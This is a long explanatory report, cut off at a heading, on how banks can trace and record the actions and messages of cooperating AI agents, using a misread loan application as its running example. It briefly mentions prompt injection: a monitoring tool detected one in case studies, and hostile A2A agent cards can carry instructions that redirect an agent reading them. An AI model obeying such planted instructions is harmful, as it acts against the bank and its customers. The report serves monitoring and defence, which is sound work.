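# Observing AI agents that work together in a bank: their actions, reasons, messages and group behaviour

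## Agents in banks, and what it means to observe them

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model (a model that takes in text and produces text) to plan a series of steps, and carries them out through tools such as databases, payment systems or other agents. The program sends the model a task and a list of tools. The model returns text naming a tool and its inputs. The program runs that tool, adds the result to the text and sends everything back, repeating this until the model returns a final answer. A chatbot only answers a question about mortgage rates, while an agent handling a mortgage application can look up the applicant's accounts, request a missing payslip, calculate what the applicant can afford and write the result into the lending system. No programmer has fixed the order of those steps in advance.

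Banks use the word "agent" more loosely than this. In Technology Record's *Agentic AI marks new operational phase for financial services*, the Bank of England's chief technology officer, Simon Bullers, describes an AI rollout to every colleague. The Bank has 2,000 agents across 5,800 employees and expects to have 5,000. That is roughly one agent for every three people, so many of them are presumably small assistants for routine office work, with no power to move money. This looser usage affects how to read the adoption figures below.

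A multi-agent system consists of several agents that exchange work or information, or that act on the same accounts, limits or markets. In one common arrangement, an orchestrator (either an agent or an ordinary program) divides a task among specialist agents. The specialists return their results to the orchestrator, which decides what to pass on and to whom. A hand-off is any point at which one agent passes work or information to another.

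A fixed sequence doesn't need those decisions, because each agent always passes its result to the same next agent. This is easier to follow, since the order is known beforehand, but an agent late in the sequence usually works only with what the agent before it passed on.

Agents can also form a system without exchanging messages. Suppose two credit agents in different departments both look up how much the bank may still lend to restaurants, find £5m, and each approve a £4m loan within the same minute. Each checked the limit correctly, but the bank has now exceeded it by £3m. Patterns like this, which nobody can find by examining each agent alone, are called emergent behaviour. The AI Consortium, a forum that the Bank of England runs with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator, has discussed the wider risk. According to its *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*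 (2026), members expected that agents may act on their own across multiple systems, and traced failures to a combination of speed, autonomy and shared dependencies. They added that failures could be correlated even where the underlying models differ.

### A loan that goes wrong without an error

The same example illustrates each concept below. A small wholesaler applies to its bank for a loan of £600,000. An orchestrator receives the application and assigns the work to five agents. The document agent extracts figures from the accounts the firm uploaded. The identity agent checks the directors against identity records and sanctions lists. The credit agent decides whether the firm can afford the loan, the pricing agent sets the interest rate, and the payment agent releases the money.

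The wholesaler's accounts show yearly revenue of £1.2m, but the document agent reads it as £12m. Suppose the bank's policy caps a loan of this type at a quarter of yearly revenue. With the true figure, the cap would be £300,000 and the credit agent would refuse the £600,000 the wholesaler wants. The misread figure raises the cap to £3m, so the credit agent approves the loan. The pricing agent offers a low rate because the debt looks small beside the revenue. The identity agent correctly finds nothing wrong with the directors, and the payment agent sends the £600,000 to the correct account.

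No error message appears. Ordinary software raises an error when a call fails, a field is empty or a value has the wrong type, but here every call returns on time and £12m is a valid number in the right field. An engineer who tested the credit agent on the inputs it received would find that it applied the policy exactly, and would find no fault in the pricing or payment agents either. The mistake shows only when somebody compares the document agent's output with the source page, and no later step requires an agent to open that page again.

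### What observability means

Around 1960, the engineer Rudolf Kalman introduced the term observability into control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and processes. Control theory describes a system by its state and its outputs. The state is the set of quantities that, together with later inputs, determines how the system will behave. The outputs are the quantities that instruments measure from outside. A system is observable if we can work out its initial state from its known inputs and its outputs over a finite period.

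For example, two credit agents might hold exposures x₁ and x₂, the amounts in £m that the bank stands to lose if the borrowers default. The log records only their sum, y = x₁ + x₂, which is 100. The split could be 60 and 40, or 90 and 10. If neither exposure changes, further readings of 100 add no information, so the system is unobservable.

Now suppose that x₁ stays constant while x₂ grows by 10% a month, and that the bank knows this. The log reads 100 in the first month and 104 in the second. The rise of 4 must be a tenth of x₂'s first-month value, so x₂ was 40 and x₁ was 60. The bank can recover the split even though the log still records only the total. Kalman's general test covers both cases. It applies to a linear system with n state variables, where the state moves by x(t+1) = Ax(t) and the output is y(t) = Cx(t). The system is observable exactly when the matrix formed by stacking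 C, CA, and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n, meaning that n of its rows are linearly independent. With constant exposures the rows are (1, 1) and (1, 1), so the rank is 1, but growth in the second exposure changes the second row to (1, 1.1) and raises the rank to 2.

An observer can find out what happened inside a system by recording more of it or by knowing the laws that govern how it changes. The second method is mostly unavailable for agents built on language models, because nobody has equations that give an agent's next step from its last one. A bank can therefore seldom reconstruct what its records left out.

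Software engineers borrowed the word "observability" from Kalman and use it more loosely, to mean how far someone can work out what happened inside a system from its telemetry, the measurements, log entries and other records that it emits while it runs. The reasoning about the two exposures also applies to the loan. If the bank stores only the decision and the revenue figure behind it, the record fits both the possibility that the accounts really show £12m and the possibility that the document agent misread them. To tell these apart, the bank has to keep the extracted figure together with a pointer to the page and a link to each later step that used it. Engineers call the linked record of all steps for one task a trace.

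A bank can have monitoring without observability, or the reverse, although people often use the words interchangeably. Monitoring means watching chosen signals for chosen conditions. A monitor on the loan system might raise an alert when an agent takes longer than five seconds or when the weekly approval rate leaves its usual band, but one bad loan would trigger neither alert. An engineer could add a rule that compares the extracted revenue with the firm's last tax return, which would catch the misreading, but only if somebody had thought of it beforehand. Observability concerns the questions for which nobody wrote a rule, such as whether an investigator can find out where the £12m came from if the wholesaler defaults eight months later. A bank with many dashboards may still be unable to answer such questions, and a bank with excellent records may have nobody looking at them.

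Explainability concerns how a single model gets from its inputs to its output, so it would not have helped much here. A perfect explanation of the credit agent's decision would correctly cite the revenue of £12m and the cap of £3m. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) covers three meetings with banks and insurers in late 2025. Several participants argued that risk managers could not keep up the traditional emphasis on a model's inner workings as models grew more complex, and several wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on what the broader system produces. For the loan, it is more useful to look at the broader system, because the fault entered with one agent and caused damage through the others.

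Human oversight means that a person can approve, correct or stop what the agents do. It depends on the records that person sees. If a loan officer had been required to approve the wholesaler's application, the officer would have seen revenue of £12m, clean identity checks and a modest loan, and would probably have signed. Agents can also take far more steps than people can check. At the end of June 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said it was unlikely to be realistic to rely on a human in the loop for every agent action, according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026).

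### How far banks have got

The best official evidence comes from the UK. On 26 October 2026 the Bank of England and the FCA published their fourth survey of the sector, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). The headline percentages refer to two different groups of firms, which press accounts tend to merge but Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) separates. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% use AI. The figures on agents come from the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% of which had deployed agents.

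The agents vary a good deal in what they are allowed to do. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the breakdown below, and the last column adds the approximate number of firms. The shares overlap because one firm can run several types of agent.

| What the agents may do | Share of the 105 firms | Firms |
|---|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% | 84 |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
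| Act alone, with human approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Start and complete actions with little real-time human involvement | 2% | 2 |

The figure for broad autonomy therefore comes from about two firms. The 80% is also uncertain, because nothing is known about agents at the 91 firms that did not complete the full survey. If none of them had any, the share among all respondents would be 43%, and if all of them did, it would be 89%. Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) notes that the survey was voluntary, and firms with something to report may have been more willing to complete the full version. The largest firms also strongly affect the results, since the top ten respondents accounted for 43% of all the AI systems reported, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

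The loan example is ahead of most current practice. Productivity and coding agents were the most widespread types in the survey, and according to DIGIT no more than 9% of firms used agents, or planned to in the coming year, to approve customer outcomes, initiate payments or execute trades. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Financial Times, lists JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among the firms that do not let AI decide trades by itself. In most banks today, a person would still have to approve the loan, working from the credit agent's tidy file.

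The share of firms with autonomous agents depends heavily on the definition of autonomy. If only broad autonomy counts, the share is 2%. If acting within predefined rules also counts, it is between 46% and 70% of the 105 firms, depending on how much the lower three rows of the table overlap. A survey that asked only whether a firm's agents act autonomously could get either result from the same firms.

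The choice of respondents affects the figures just as much, as two 2026 surveys from Hong Kong show. The city's securities regulator surveyed 20 large institutions and their 78 licensed affiliates in July and August. It found that 30% were using agentic AI and another 25% were running pilots, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！*. The research centre of the Hong Kong Academy of Finance ran its survey between January and July and found that 13% were using agentic AI and a further 56% planned to adopt it, as HK01's *GenAI港金融機構應用比例激增至90%* reports. The regulator surveyed large groups, which probably explains much of the difference.

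Agent use also varies between parts of a bank. SaaScada, which sells core banking software, surveyed 150 innovation leaders at UK banks in March 2026. The Paypers' *SaaScada finds UK banks unprepared for agentic AI* reports that only 31% were actively deploying AI of any type in core operational or decision-making processes, and that 12% were very confident they could explain AI-driven decisions to a regulator. SaaScada has an interest in showing that older systems hold banks back, but its result broadly fits the UK survey, since a bank can have agents in its software department and none in lending.

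The evidence on monitoring is thinner and comes mostly from companies that sell monitoring. In the Bank and FCA survey, 94% of the full respondents had firm-wide AI policies, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring. Legal 500 lists this monitoring among controls on data risk, and the figure covers AI in general, so it doesn't directly measure how many firms monitor their agents.

New Relic, which sells an observability platform, asked about agents in a worldwide survey of 2,575 people, including 278 IT and engineering staff in finance. Under30CEO reports that 38% of the financial respondents monitored agentic systems, compared with 44% of the wider group, and that 22% of financial firms ran agents with no monitoring. It is unclear from the published summary whether the 22% covers all financial respondents or only firms that have agents. If both financial percentages refer to all respondents,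 about 60% have agents and more than a third of those don't monitor them. If the 22% refers only to firms with agents, the problem is much smaller. Engineers are well placed to know whether telemetry exists, which makes the survey more credible, but several respondents may work for the same bank, and a large monitoring gap helps New Relic's sales.

The company's own series also shows how much survey results depend on wording. New Relic's January edition, *$1.8 Million Per Hour* (2026), found that half of financial firms used "AI monitoring", while the later edition found that 42% monitored AI applications. It seems unlikely that firms stopped monitoring between the two editions, and a change in the question or the respondents is the simpler explanation.

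Coverage is weak evidence of quality. A bank could count among the 38% because it tracks how quickly its agents respond, and still miss a failure in response quality such as the document agent's misread revenue. Splunk, Cisco's observability business, surveyed 2,050 operations and engineering staff, and 56% could not measure such things as the quality of a language model's responses, according to IT-Online's *Avoid the hidden costs of AI agents* (2026). Communication between agents gets even less systematic attention. In Dynatrace's *New Global Report Finds Enterprises Hitting Agentic AI Inflection Point*, a survey of 919 senior leaders by another vendor, 44% still reviewed it by hand. Both samples extend well beyond banking, so they give at most a rough idea of where banks stand.

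Many banks also depend on outside suppliers for the records. Third-party systems made up 53% of the AI systems that firms in the UK survey rated highly material. Lewis Silkin reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for the systems they had built themselves, and 24% for those they had bought. For highly material systems from outside suppliers, 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and on contract terms. If the wholesaler's bank had bought its document agent, it could trace the £12m back to the scanned page only if the supplier had chosen to record the pointer and the contract gave the bank access to it.

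## Recording what each agent did

A trace consists of spans. Each span describes one step, which may be as small as a database lookup or as large as an agent's entire run. It has a name, a start and end time, a status that shows whether the step raised an error, and descriptive fields such as the name of the model. It also carries three identifiers:

- The trace ID is the same for every step of one task.
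- The span ID belongs to that step alone.
- The parent ID is the span ID of the step that started this one. The first step, the root span, has no parent.

Software can use these identifiers to rebuild a task from records that arrive separately and out of order. It gathers all spans with the same trace ID, puts the root span at the top and places every other span beneath its parent.

### How separate programs write into one trace

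The loan agents may run as separate programs on separate machines, so each program has to learn the trace ID from its caller. Much tracing software uses Trace Context for this, a standard of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). For the loan, it works as follows:

1. The orchestrator receives the application, generates a random trace ID and opens the root span.
2. Before it calls the document agent, it adds a line named `traceparent` to the request. The line holds a version number, the trace ID, the ID of the orchestrator's current span and a flag.
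3. The document agent reads the line and opens a span of its own, with the same trace ID, a new span ID and the orchestrator's span as parent.
4. When the document agent calls a tool, it passes on the trace ID and puts its own span ID in the parent position.
5. Each program sends its finished spans to a collector, a program that receives telemetry and forwards it to storage.

The line might read `00-a3f1c2d4e5b60718293a4b5c6d7e8f90-1b2c3d4e5f607182-01`. The 32 characters after the version number are the trace ID, and the next 16 are the ID of the calling span. The final 01 means the caller marked this trace for recording.

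If one program ignores the line, the next one starts a new trace, and the bank is left with two unlinked fragments. Long pauses cause the same problem. If a loan officer takes two days to approve the application, the original request will have ended, so the payment agent can continue the trace only if the `traceparent` line was saved with the application. Traces can also break where agents connect to tools, which many do through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. Conventions exist for carrying trace context across MCP, but *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) cautions that not every MCP implementation follows them yet.

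### The loan as a trace

The table shows a simplified trace of the wholesaler's loan. All eleven spans share one trace ID, and short numbers replace the span IDs. A real trace would include model calls under every agent, but the table shows only the document agent's call.

| Span | Parent | Step | Seconds | Selected fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Run workflow: business loan | 0.0–38.6 | Application number |
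| 2 | 1 | Run document agent | 0.2–14.1 | Agent version |
| 3 | 2 | Tool: fetch accounts | 0.4–1.0 | Document number |
| 4 | 2 | Model call: extract figures | 1.1–13.9 | Model name; 21,000 tokens in, 400 out |
| 5 | 1 | Run identity agent | 0.2–5.3 | Agent version |
| 6 | 5 | Tool: search sanctions list | 0.9–2.0 | Matches: 0 |
| 7 | 1 | Run credit agent | 14.3–25.0 | Agent version |
| 8 | 7 | Tool: apply lending policy | 20.1–20.2 | Revenue £12m; cap £3m; result: pass |
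| 9 | 1 | Run pricing agent | 25.2–32.7 | Agent version |
| 10 | 1 | Run payment agent | 32.9–38.4 | Agent version |
| 11 | 10 | Tool: send payment | 37.0–38.1 | £600,000 |

(A token is the unit in which models process text, about four characters of English.)

Every span has the status "OK". An investigator can see that the document and identity agents worked at the same time, that the credit agent started after both had finished, and how long each step took. The wrong revenue first appears in span 8. To find out where it came from, the investigator needs the text the model returned in span 4 and the page the tool fetched in span 3, but this trace contains neither.

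The parent IDs record which step started which, but not whose data a step used. The orchestrator started both the document agent and the credit agent, so the trace doesn't show whether the credit agent took its revenue figure from the document agent or from an old tax return in the bank's database. The bank could remove the ambiguity by giving the extracted figure its own reference number and repeating that number in every span that uses the figure. Recording the hand-offs as spans would also help, if they include what the agents passed on.

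### A shared vocabulary

If one team stores the model's name under `model` and another under `llm_name`, a search for one will miss the other. To prevent this, OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that supplies common formats and software for telemetry, publishes agreed names called semantic conventions. Its generative AI group started in April 2024 with names for calls to models, according to the database company Greptime (2026), and later added names for agents, tools, message content and quality scores.

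OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines separate spans for creating an agent (`create_agent`), running it (`invoke_agent`) and using a tool (`execute_tool`). A call to a chat model usually appears as a `chat` span. The `invoke_workflow` span covers a process that coordinates several agents, as the root span of the loan does.

Whether a group of agents produces a workflow span depends on the framework used to build it. OpenTelemetry tells developers to use the span only where their software can reliably distinguish a workflow from an agent. CrewAI, a framework for building groups of agents, has a separate concept for the group, so it should report workflows. ADK, another framework, treats the coordinator as another agent, so it should report `invoke_agent` instead. If a bank built its loan process in both frameworks, a count of workflow spans would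 include only the CrewAI version.

The conventions also set a requirement level for each field. When a remote agent is run, only the operation and the model provider are always required. The agent's identifier, name and version are required only when they apply or are available, so a trace of five nameless agents could comply even if an investigator couldn't tell them apart. The provider field may also be wrong, since some services pass requests on to other companies' models. It is safer to compare it with the separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered. For example, an application might request `gpt-4` and get its answer from the dated version `gpt-4-0613`.

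By default, tracing software leaves out the text of messages and the standing instructions that the model receives. Somebody has to turn on their capture. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* warns that messages are likely to contain personal data, and an earlier edition, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, listed privacy first among its reasons for letting users turn capture off. This is a sensible default for general software. Without it, the wholesaler's accounts and its directors' identity documents would end up in a system that many engineers can search.

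But the default also removes the text that an investigator needs most. Without it, span 4 shows that a model processed 21,000 tokens and returned 400, but does not include the £12m. A bank can store the text separately, with stricter access, and keep only a reference to it in the span. Since September 2025, OpenTelemetry's Python tools have included a hook for sending content to other storage. The bank still has to decide who may read the stored text and when to delete it.

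### Comparing records over several years

OpenTelemetry still gives these conventions the status "Development", which means that names can change. Shah (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, reported that the project had stabilised them in June 2026, but the project's own pages don't support this. In that month, version 1.42.0 of the general conventions moved all the generative AI definitions to a separate repository, as the monitoring vendor Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reports. OpenTelemetry's own notice, *Moved*, gives the new location but doesn't mention stabilisation.

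Wang found the new repository still marked "Development" in August, with no official release as of the 21st. Datadog's monthly headlines up to October don't mention a stable release either. Shah's sample code is further evidence against his claim. It uses `gen_ai.system`, which OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists as replaced, and `gen_ai.prompt`, which it lists as removed without a replacement. Shah may have mistaken the move for a stable release.

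For a bank, the main risk is that a search misses old records without giving an error message. Suppose that in 2028 the bank wants to know whether the documents its agent processes have become longer since 2025. Older records store the length of the incoming text under `gen_ai.usage.prompt_tokens`, and newer ones store it under `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`. A search for the newer name would skip the early years, and on the resulting chart the agent would seem to have started work partway through the period. Values can change too. For example, the provider xAI appears as `xai` in the old field and as `x_ai` in the new one.

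Two agents in one bank may also follow different versions of the conventions on the same day, because OpenTelemetry asked the makers of existing tracing software to keep producing the older format by default and to offer the newer one as a setting. The older default protects existing dashboards, but installing an update doesn't necessarily change the output. In a conference talk in May 2026, Groves (2026), a Datadog engineer, described teams that believed they were sending data in version 1.37 but were sending older or non-standard data.

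Automatic conversion solves part of the problem. Datadog reports that OpenTelemetry's collector gained a component that translates fields from two rival vocabularies into the official one. However, the project has accepted a proposal to replace the files that list changes between versions with complete definitions of each version. A bank could use these definitions to check data, but it would still have to work out how old fields correspond to new ones.

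A bank can protect itself by storing the version of the conventions with every span, keeping the original record unchanged and translating only a copy. It could also define its own names for the few fields on which a lending decision depends, such as the source page, the revenue figure and the version of the lending policy, and change those names only when it decides to.

### Which agent acted, and for whom

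The document agent needs an identifier that stays the same when somebody renames the agent or moves it to another server, because its name alone isn't enough to identify what acted. If the agent gets a new identifier at every restart, the bank can't find all the loans it worked on.

The agent's identifier must be recorded with a version, because an agent's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. Suppose somebody edits the document agent's instructions on 3 March, and it starts misreading documents that afternoon. If the version field still reads 1.0.0, the bank can't separate the loans processed before the edit from those processed after. OpenTelemetry has fields for the agent's version and for the name of a prompt (the instruction text sent to the model), but lets the bank decide what counts as a new version. A cautious bank would change the version number whenever the model,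 the instructions or the list of tools changes. It could also store a hash of the instructions, a short code computed from the text that changes when the text does.

The record should include the agent's permissions at the time of each action. After a bad payment, the bank will need to know whether the payment agent was allowed to send £600,000 without approval, and its permissions may have changed since. The record should also show whom the agent acted for, which could be the loan officer who submitted the application, the business lending unit or the customer. The person who owns the agent and is responsible for its behaviour may be someone else, so the record needs a separate field for each. OpenTelemetry's list of generative AI fields has none for permissions or for the person or unit the agent acted for, so banks have to add them.

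These fields are also only as reliable as the program that writes them. If all five loan agents log in to the customer database with the same account, the database's own log shows one user, and the bank cannot independently check which agent read a file. Separate credentials for each agent would make that check possible.

### Three kinds of record

Sorting the records in a trace by subject is one way to check whether anything is missing. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) proposes a logging framework for agents that divides records into operational, cognitive and contextual. The right-hand column applies this division to the document agent.

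| Kind of record | What it covers | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | Which functions ran, with their inputs, results and timing | The agent called its extraction function, which took 12.8 seconds |
| Cognitive | Prompts, model outputs and any reasoning the model wrote out | The model wrote that the revenue was £12m |
| Contextual | Dealings with outside systems such as databases, files and web services | The agent fetched the accounts from the document store |

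An investigator needs all of these records to explain the loan. The operational record shows that extraction took place and the contextual record identifies the document, but the wrong figure is in the cognitive record. OpenTelemetry's standard settings omit much of the cognitive record. It is also the hardest to interpret, because a model's written reasoning may differ from what caused its answer.

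The division is a useful checklist. The framework adds its logging while the agent runs, with little overhead according to the paper. The paper presents the framework mainly as a basis for security and accountability work, so it is better evidence of what a bank could record than of how many failures the records would reveal.

### What tracing inside the application misses

Spans exist only where somebody has added code to produce them. This code, called instrumentation, is usually in the framework that runs the agent. A separate program that the agent starts may have no instrumentation.

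Suppose the document agent has a tool for writing and running short scripts. It can't read the wholesaler's accounts directly, so it writes a script to convert them. The accounts give the revenue in millions, as "1.2", and the script removes the decimal point while cleaning the text. The output is "12", which the agent reports as £12m. The trace contains one span for the tool, with the status "OK". The span would look the same if the script had also opened other customers' files or sent data to an outside website.

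Zheng, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2025) built *AgentSight* to observe agents from outside their code. It uses eBPF, which runs small, checked programs inside the core of the Linux operating system. AgentSight collects two streams of events. One is the text that the agent exchanges with its model, which AgentSight reads in unencrypted form at the encryption library. The other is operating-system events, such as a program starting, a file opening or a connection to another machine.

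AgentSight then has to work out which events belong together. If the agent's program starts a script, the operating system records the script as the program's child, so AgentSight can attribute the script's actions to the agent. AgentSight also uses timing, since an action that follows a model's reply within a fraction of a second probably results from it, and matching text, such as a file name that appears in both the reply and the next command. A second language model then checks the combined record for problems. In the loan example, this record would contain the model's request to run the script, the script itself and every file it opened.

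In three case studies of coding agents, AgentSight detected a prompt injection, an attack in which instructions hidden in material that an agent reads redirect its behaviour. It also detected an agent wasting resources by repeating a failing line of reasoning, and delays caused by several agents waiting for one another. AgentSight slowed the agents by less than 3% on average, which would add less than 1.2 seconds to the 38.6 seconds that the loan took.

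The low overhead is encouraging, but case studies don't measure how many attacks such a tool would miss or how many false alarms it would raise. The method also suits coding agents, which constantly start programs, better than a credit agent that only calls internal services. The tool needs deep access to the machine, which a bank doesn't have when a supplier hosts the agent. Because it reads decrypted text, it also collects the personal data that OpenTelemetry leaves out by default.

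Standard tools are also beginning to support observation from outside the application. On 30 October 2026, OpenTelemetry (2026) released version 1.0.0 of its eBPF software, which observes running Linux applications without changes to their source code. This approach is more realistic for programs that an agent writes on the spot, because nobody can instrument them beforehand.

### Whether a bank can keep everything

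The volume of data from recording all of this is manageable, contrary to a common objection. A large lender that handles 20,000 applications a day, with 15 model calls for each and 200 KB of text per call, would make 300,000 calls and record 60 GB a day. That is about 22 TB a year, which would fit on a few consumer hard disks.

Reading the records costs far more than storing them. The prices in the table are round numbers chosen for illustration.

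| What the bank does with a year's records | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps them in basic cloud storage | £0.02 per GB per month | About £5,000 a year |
| Loads them into a searchable platform | £2 per GB | About £44,000 |
| Has a language model evaluate every call | 50,000 tokens per call, £1 per million tokens | About £5.5m |
| Has people review every application | 5 minutes each, 8-hour days | 208 people, every day |

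On these assumptions, evaluating the records with a model costs about a thousand times as much as storing them. OpenTelemetry has fields for quality scores and the evaluator's explanation, but it doesn't produce the scores, so the bank has to pay for the evaluation separately.

The figures also count a lot of text more than once, because an agent resends its whole history with each call. If a single agent made all 15 calls and its history grew by the same amount each time, storing only the new text would cut the volume to an eighth. With five agents making three calls each, the volume would fall by half. Scanned documents and backup copies would increase the volume. Even if they multiplied it by ten, basic storage would cost about £50,000 a year, which is affordable for a bank that processes more than seven million applications. The objection therefore applies to detailed evaluation but not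 to storage, and a bank can reasonably store everything while evaluating only part of it.

Many tracing systems store only a sample of traces, however, because operators of ordinary websites rarely need the record of one particular visit. In head sampling, the software decides whether to keep a trace when it starts, with very little information available, and the flag in the `traceparent` line passes the decision on to the other programs. OpenTelemetry specifies that the operation, the provider, the requested model and the server's address and port should be available for the decision on a model call, but all of these would be the same for a good loan and a bad one.

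How much a bank loses by keeping only a sample of traces depends on the question it needs to answer. Suppose the document agent misreads one application in 2,000, which comes to ten a day. If the bank keeps a random 1% of traces, the chance of having at least one of a month's 300 misreadings is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. So if somebody checks the sample, the bank will probably discover that misreadings happen. But if the wholesaler defaults eight months later, the chance that the bank still has the wholesaler's trace is 1%.

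In tail sampling, the software waits until the steps have finished and then chooses which traces to keep, typically those with errors or long delays. The wholesaler's loan had neither, so its trace would have been saved only by a rule written for such cases, such as keeping every application where the applicant's revenue is more than five times last year's. The software also has to hold unfinished traces in memory, and Datadog notes that OpenTelemetry's collector loses them whenever it restarts. The trace of a loan that waits two days for approval is especially likely to be lost this way.

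Sampling does the most damage when a problem involves two tasks together. For example, the two restaurant loans that together exceeded the bank's limit would normally have separate traces. If the bank kept 1% of traces and chose each one independently, it would keep both in only one case out of 10,000.

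## Recording what agents tell each other

Agents communicate whenever one of them leaves something that another reads and uses. A direct message is the obvious case, but the loan agents could also pass on information in other ways:

- The document agent saves the extracted figures in a shared file, which the credit agent opens later.
- The identity agent changes the wholesaler's status in the customer database to "verified", and the payment agent looks up the status before it releases the money.

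Neither of these looks like communication in a trace. The file appears as two tool calls, one that writes and one that reads, and the database change looks like any other update. The two steps may even sit in separate traces. To connect them, the bank has to record which version of the file or database entry each agent wrote or read. If the document agent saved a corrected file while the credit agent was working, the version number would show which figure the credit agent used. (The two restaurant loans were a different case, because neither credit agent read anything that the other had written.)

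The route messages take determines where a bank can record them. *Survey of LLM Agent Communication with MCP* (Sarkar and Sarkar, 2025) compares several arrangements already used in older software. If every agent can write to every other, n agents have n(n−1)/2 possible links, or 10 for five agents and 1,225 for fifty. With a mediator, such as the loan orchestrator, all messages pass through one program, so the bank can record them there. In a publish-subscribe system, an agent posts a message under a topic and every subscriber gets a copy. The sender's record may then show only the topic and not the receivers, so the bank needs the receivers' records to find out which agents got the message.

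### What the agent protocols carry

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is a common format that lets agents from different suppliers give each other work. It standardises four objects, which the Agentic AI Foundation describes in its guide to version 1.0.

| Object | What it contains | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent card | An agent's identity, abilities, address and login method | The document agent extracts figures from accounts |
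| Task | A piece of work with an ID, a context ID, a state, a history and results | Extract the wholesaler's figures; state: completed |
| Message | Text, raw bytes, a web address or structured data | The request, with a link to the accounts |
| Artifact | What the task produced | The extracted figures |

The context ID groups related tasks, so all the work on one loan could share it. A2A doesn't require an agent to reveal its plans, tools or reasoning. A complete A2A log would therefore contain the £12m that the document agent returned, but nothing about how the agent read the page.

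A2A also doesn't guarantee that anyone saves what agents send through it. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that the standard software holds tasks in memory by default. A restart erases them unless the bank has connected a database. Tracing is an optional extra that the bank has to install.

Some records are also easy to misread. When an agent needs a credential or a person's approval, it moves the task to the state `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED`. If the payment agent did this before sending the £600,000, the A2A record would show that it asked for approval. The state change grants nothing, so the bank would have to look in another system to find out whether approval was given. Ghumare advises sending credentials through a separate channel, because every agent along the chain could read them in a message.

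The bank should also keep a copy of each agent card its agents used, since the card's owner may later publish a different one. An agent that reads a card puts the card's text into a model's prompt, so a hostile card can contain instructions that redirect that agent. A digital signature shows that nobody has changed the card since its owner signed it, but the bank still has to decide whether to trust the owner.

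In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a request contains a tool's name and inputs, and the reply contains the result. Information can also pass between agents through MCP, for example when the identity agent and the payment agent both use it to access the same customer database.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project has decided that trace context goes in a request's `_meta` metadata field, under the name `traceparent`, which web requests also use. Developers still have to pass on the trace context to link the traces, according to Langfuse, which makes tracing software, because the agent and the tool produce separate traces by default. In March 2026 the developer Kludex (2026) proposed built-in tracing for MCP's Python software, with one span when the agent sends a request and another when the tool handles it. Even with this change, the software records no spans until the user configures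 a tracing system.

Agents processing a single loan may use both protocols. The orchestrator could send a task to the document agent through A2A, and the document agent could then fetch the accounts through MCP. Ghumare notes that developers have to instrument each layer separately and recommends putting the A2A task ID and context ID in every span from the start.

### Matching a sent message with a received one

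The bank needs records from both the sender and the receiver to check whether a message arrived intact. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that creates one span when an agent sends a message and another when an agent receives it. The table shows the tool's fields for the document agent's reply, filled in with invented values.

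| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Source and target agent | Document agent; orchestrator | Shows who sent the message to whom |
| Edge ID | document-orchestrator | Groups all messages on the same link |
| Message ID | msg-204 | Matches the send span with the receive span |
| Channel | Direct message | Separates different routes |
| Preview | "Figures from the accounts…" | Helps a person recognise the message |
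| Hash | 9f3c… | Shows whether the text changed |

When the document agent sends its reply, the tool adds trace context to the message. At the receiving end, the tool reads this context and links the receive span to the send span. If both spans exist and the hashes match, the message arrived unchanged. If the hashes differ, something altered the text on the way. If a send span has no matching receive span, either the message was lost or nobody instrumented the receiver.

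The tool can also cause faults on purpose. It can delay, drop or cut short a message, and make tools and model calls time out or return malformed answers. It marks the fault in the affected span and keeps the rest of the trace structure the same, so a developer can compare a faulty run with a normal one.

Seyedghorban and colleagues injected only one-second delays, so their experiments covered much less than this list suggests. They tested two systems that write software. One was a small demonstration with a planning agent and a coding agent, and the other was ChatDev, a larger group of agents that design, write and test programs. Each system attempted 30 programming tasks five times under each condition. They divided the extra running time by the injected delay and called the result amplification. Since the delay was always one second, the amplification equals the number of extra seconds.

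| System | Where the delay occurred | Mean amplification | Median amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | One model call | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Demonstration | One message between agents | 1.30 | 1.39 |
| ChatDev | One model call | 48.1 | 13.9 |
| ChatDev | One message between agents | 59.2 | 6.6 |

Seyedghorban and colleagues conclude that a small delay can cascade through a complex system, and that delaying messages does more damage than delaying model calls. The second conclusion doesn't hold for the ChatDev medians, where delaying a message had the smaller effect. The means are also far above the medians, so a few very slow runs probably account for much of the difference.

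There is also reason to doubt the first conclusion. The researchers point out that the same task can run differently each time, but they don't report how much the normal ChatDev runs differed from each other. A one-second pause wouldn't normally change what the agents write, so ordinary variation could explain much of the 59 seconds. Comparing two sets of normal runs would have shown how large that variation is.

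The paper offers banks a good model for recording messages, but little evidence that the records would expose a lost or altered message. The experiments didn't include such a fault, and developers still have to compare the traces themselves. The paper also studied software engineering, where running the program can reveal many mistakes, whereas a wrong revenue figure at a bank may stay hidden until the borrower defaults.

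### Microsoft's proposal for a standard span

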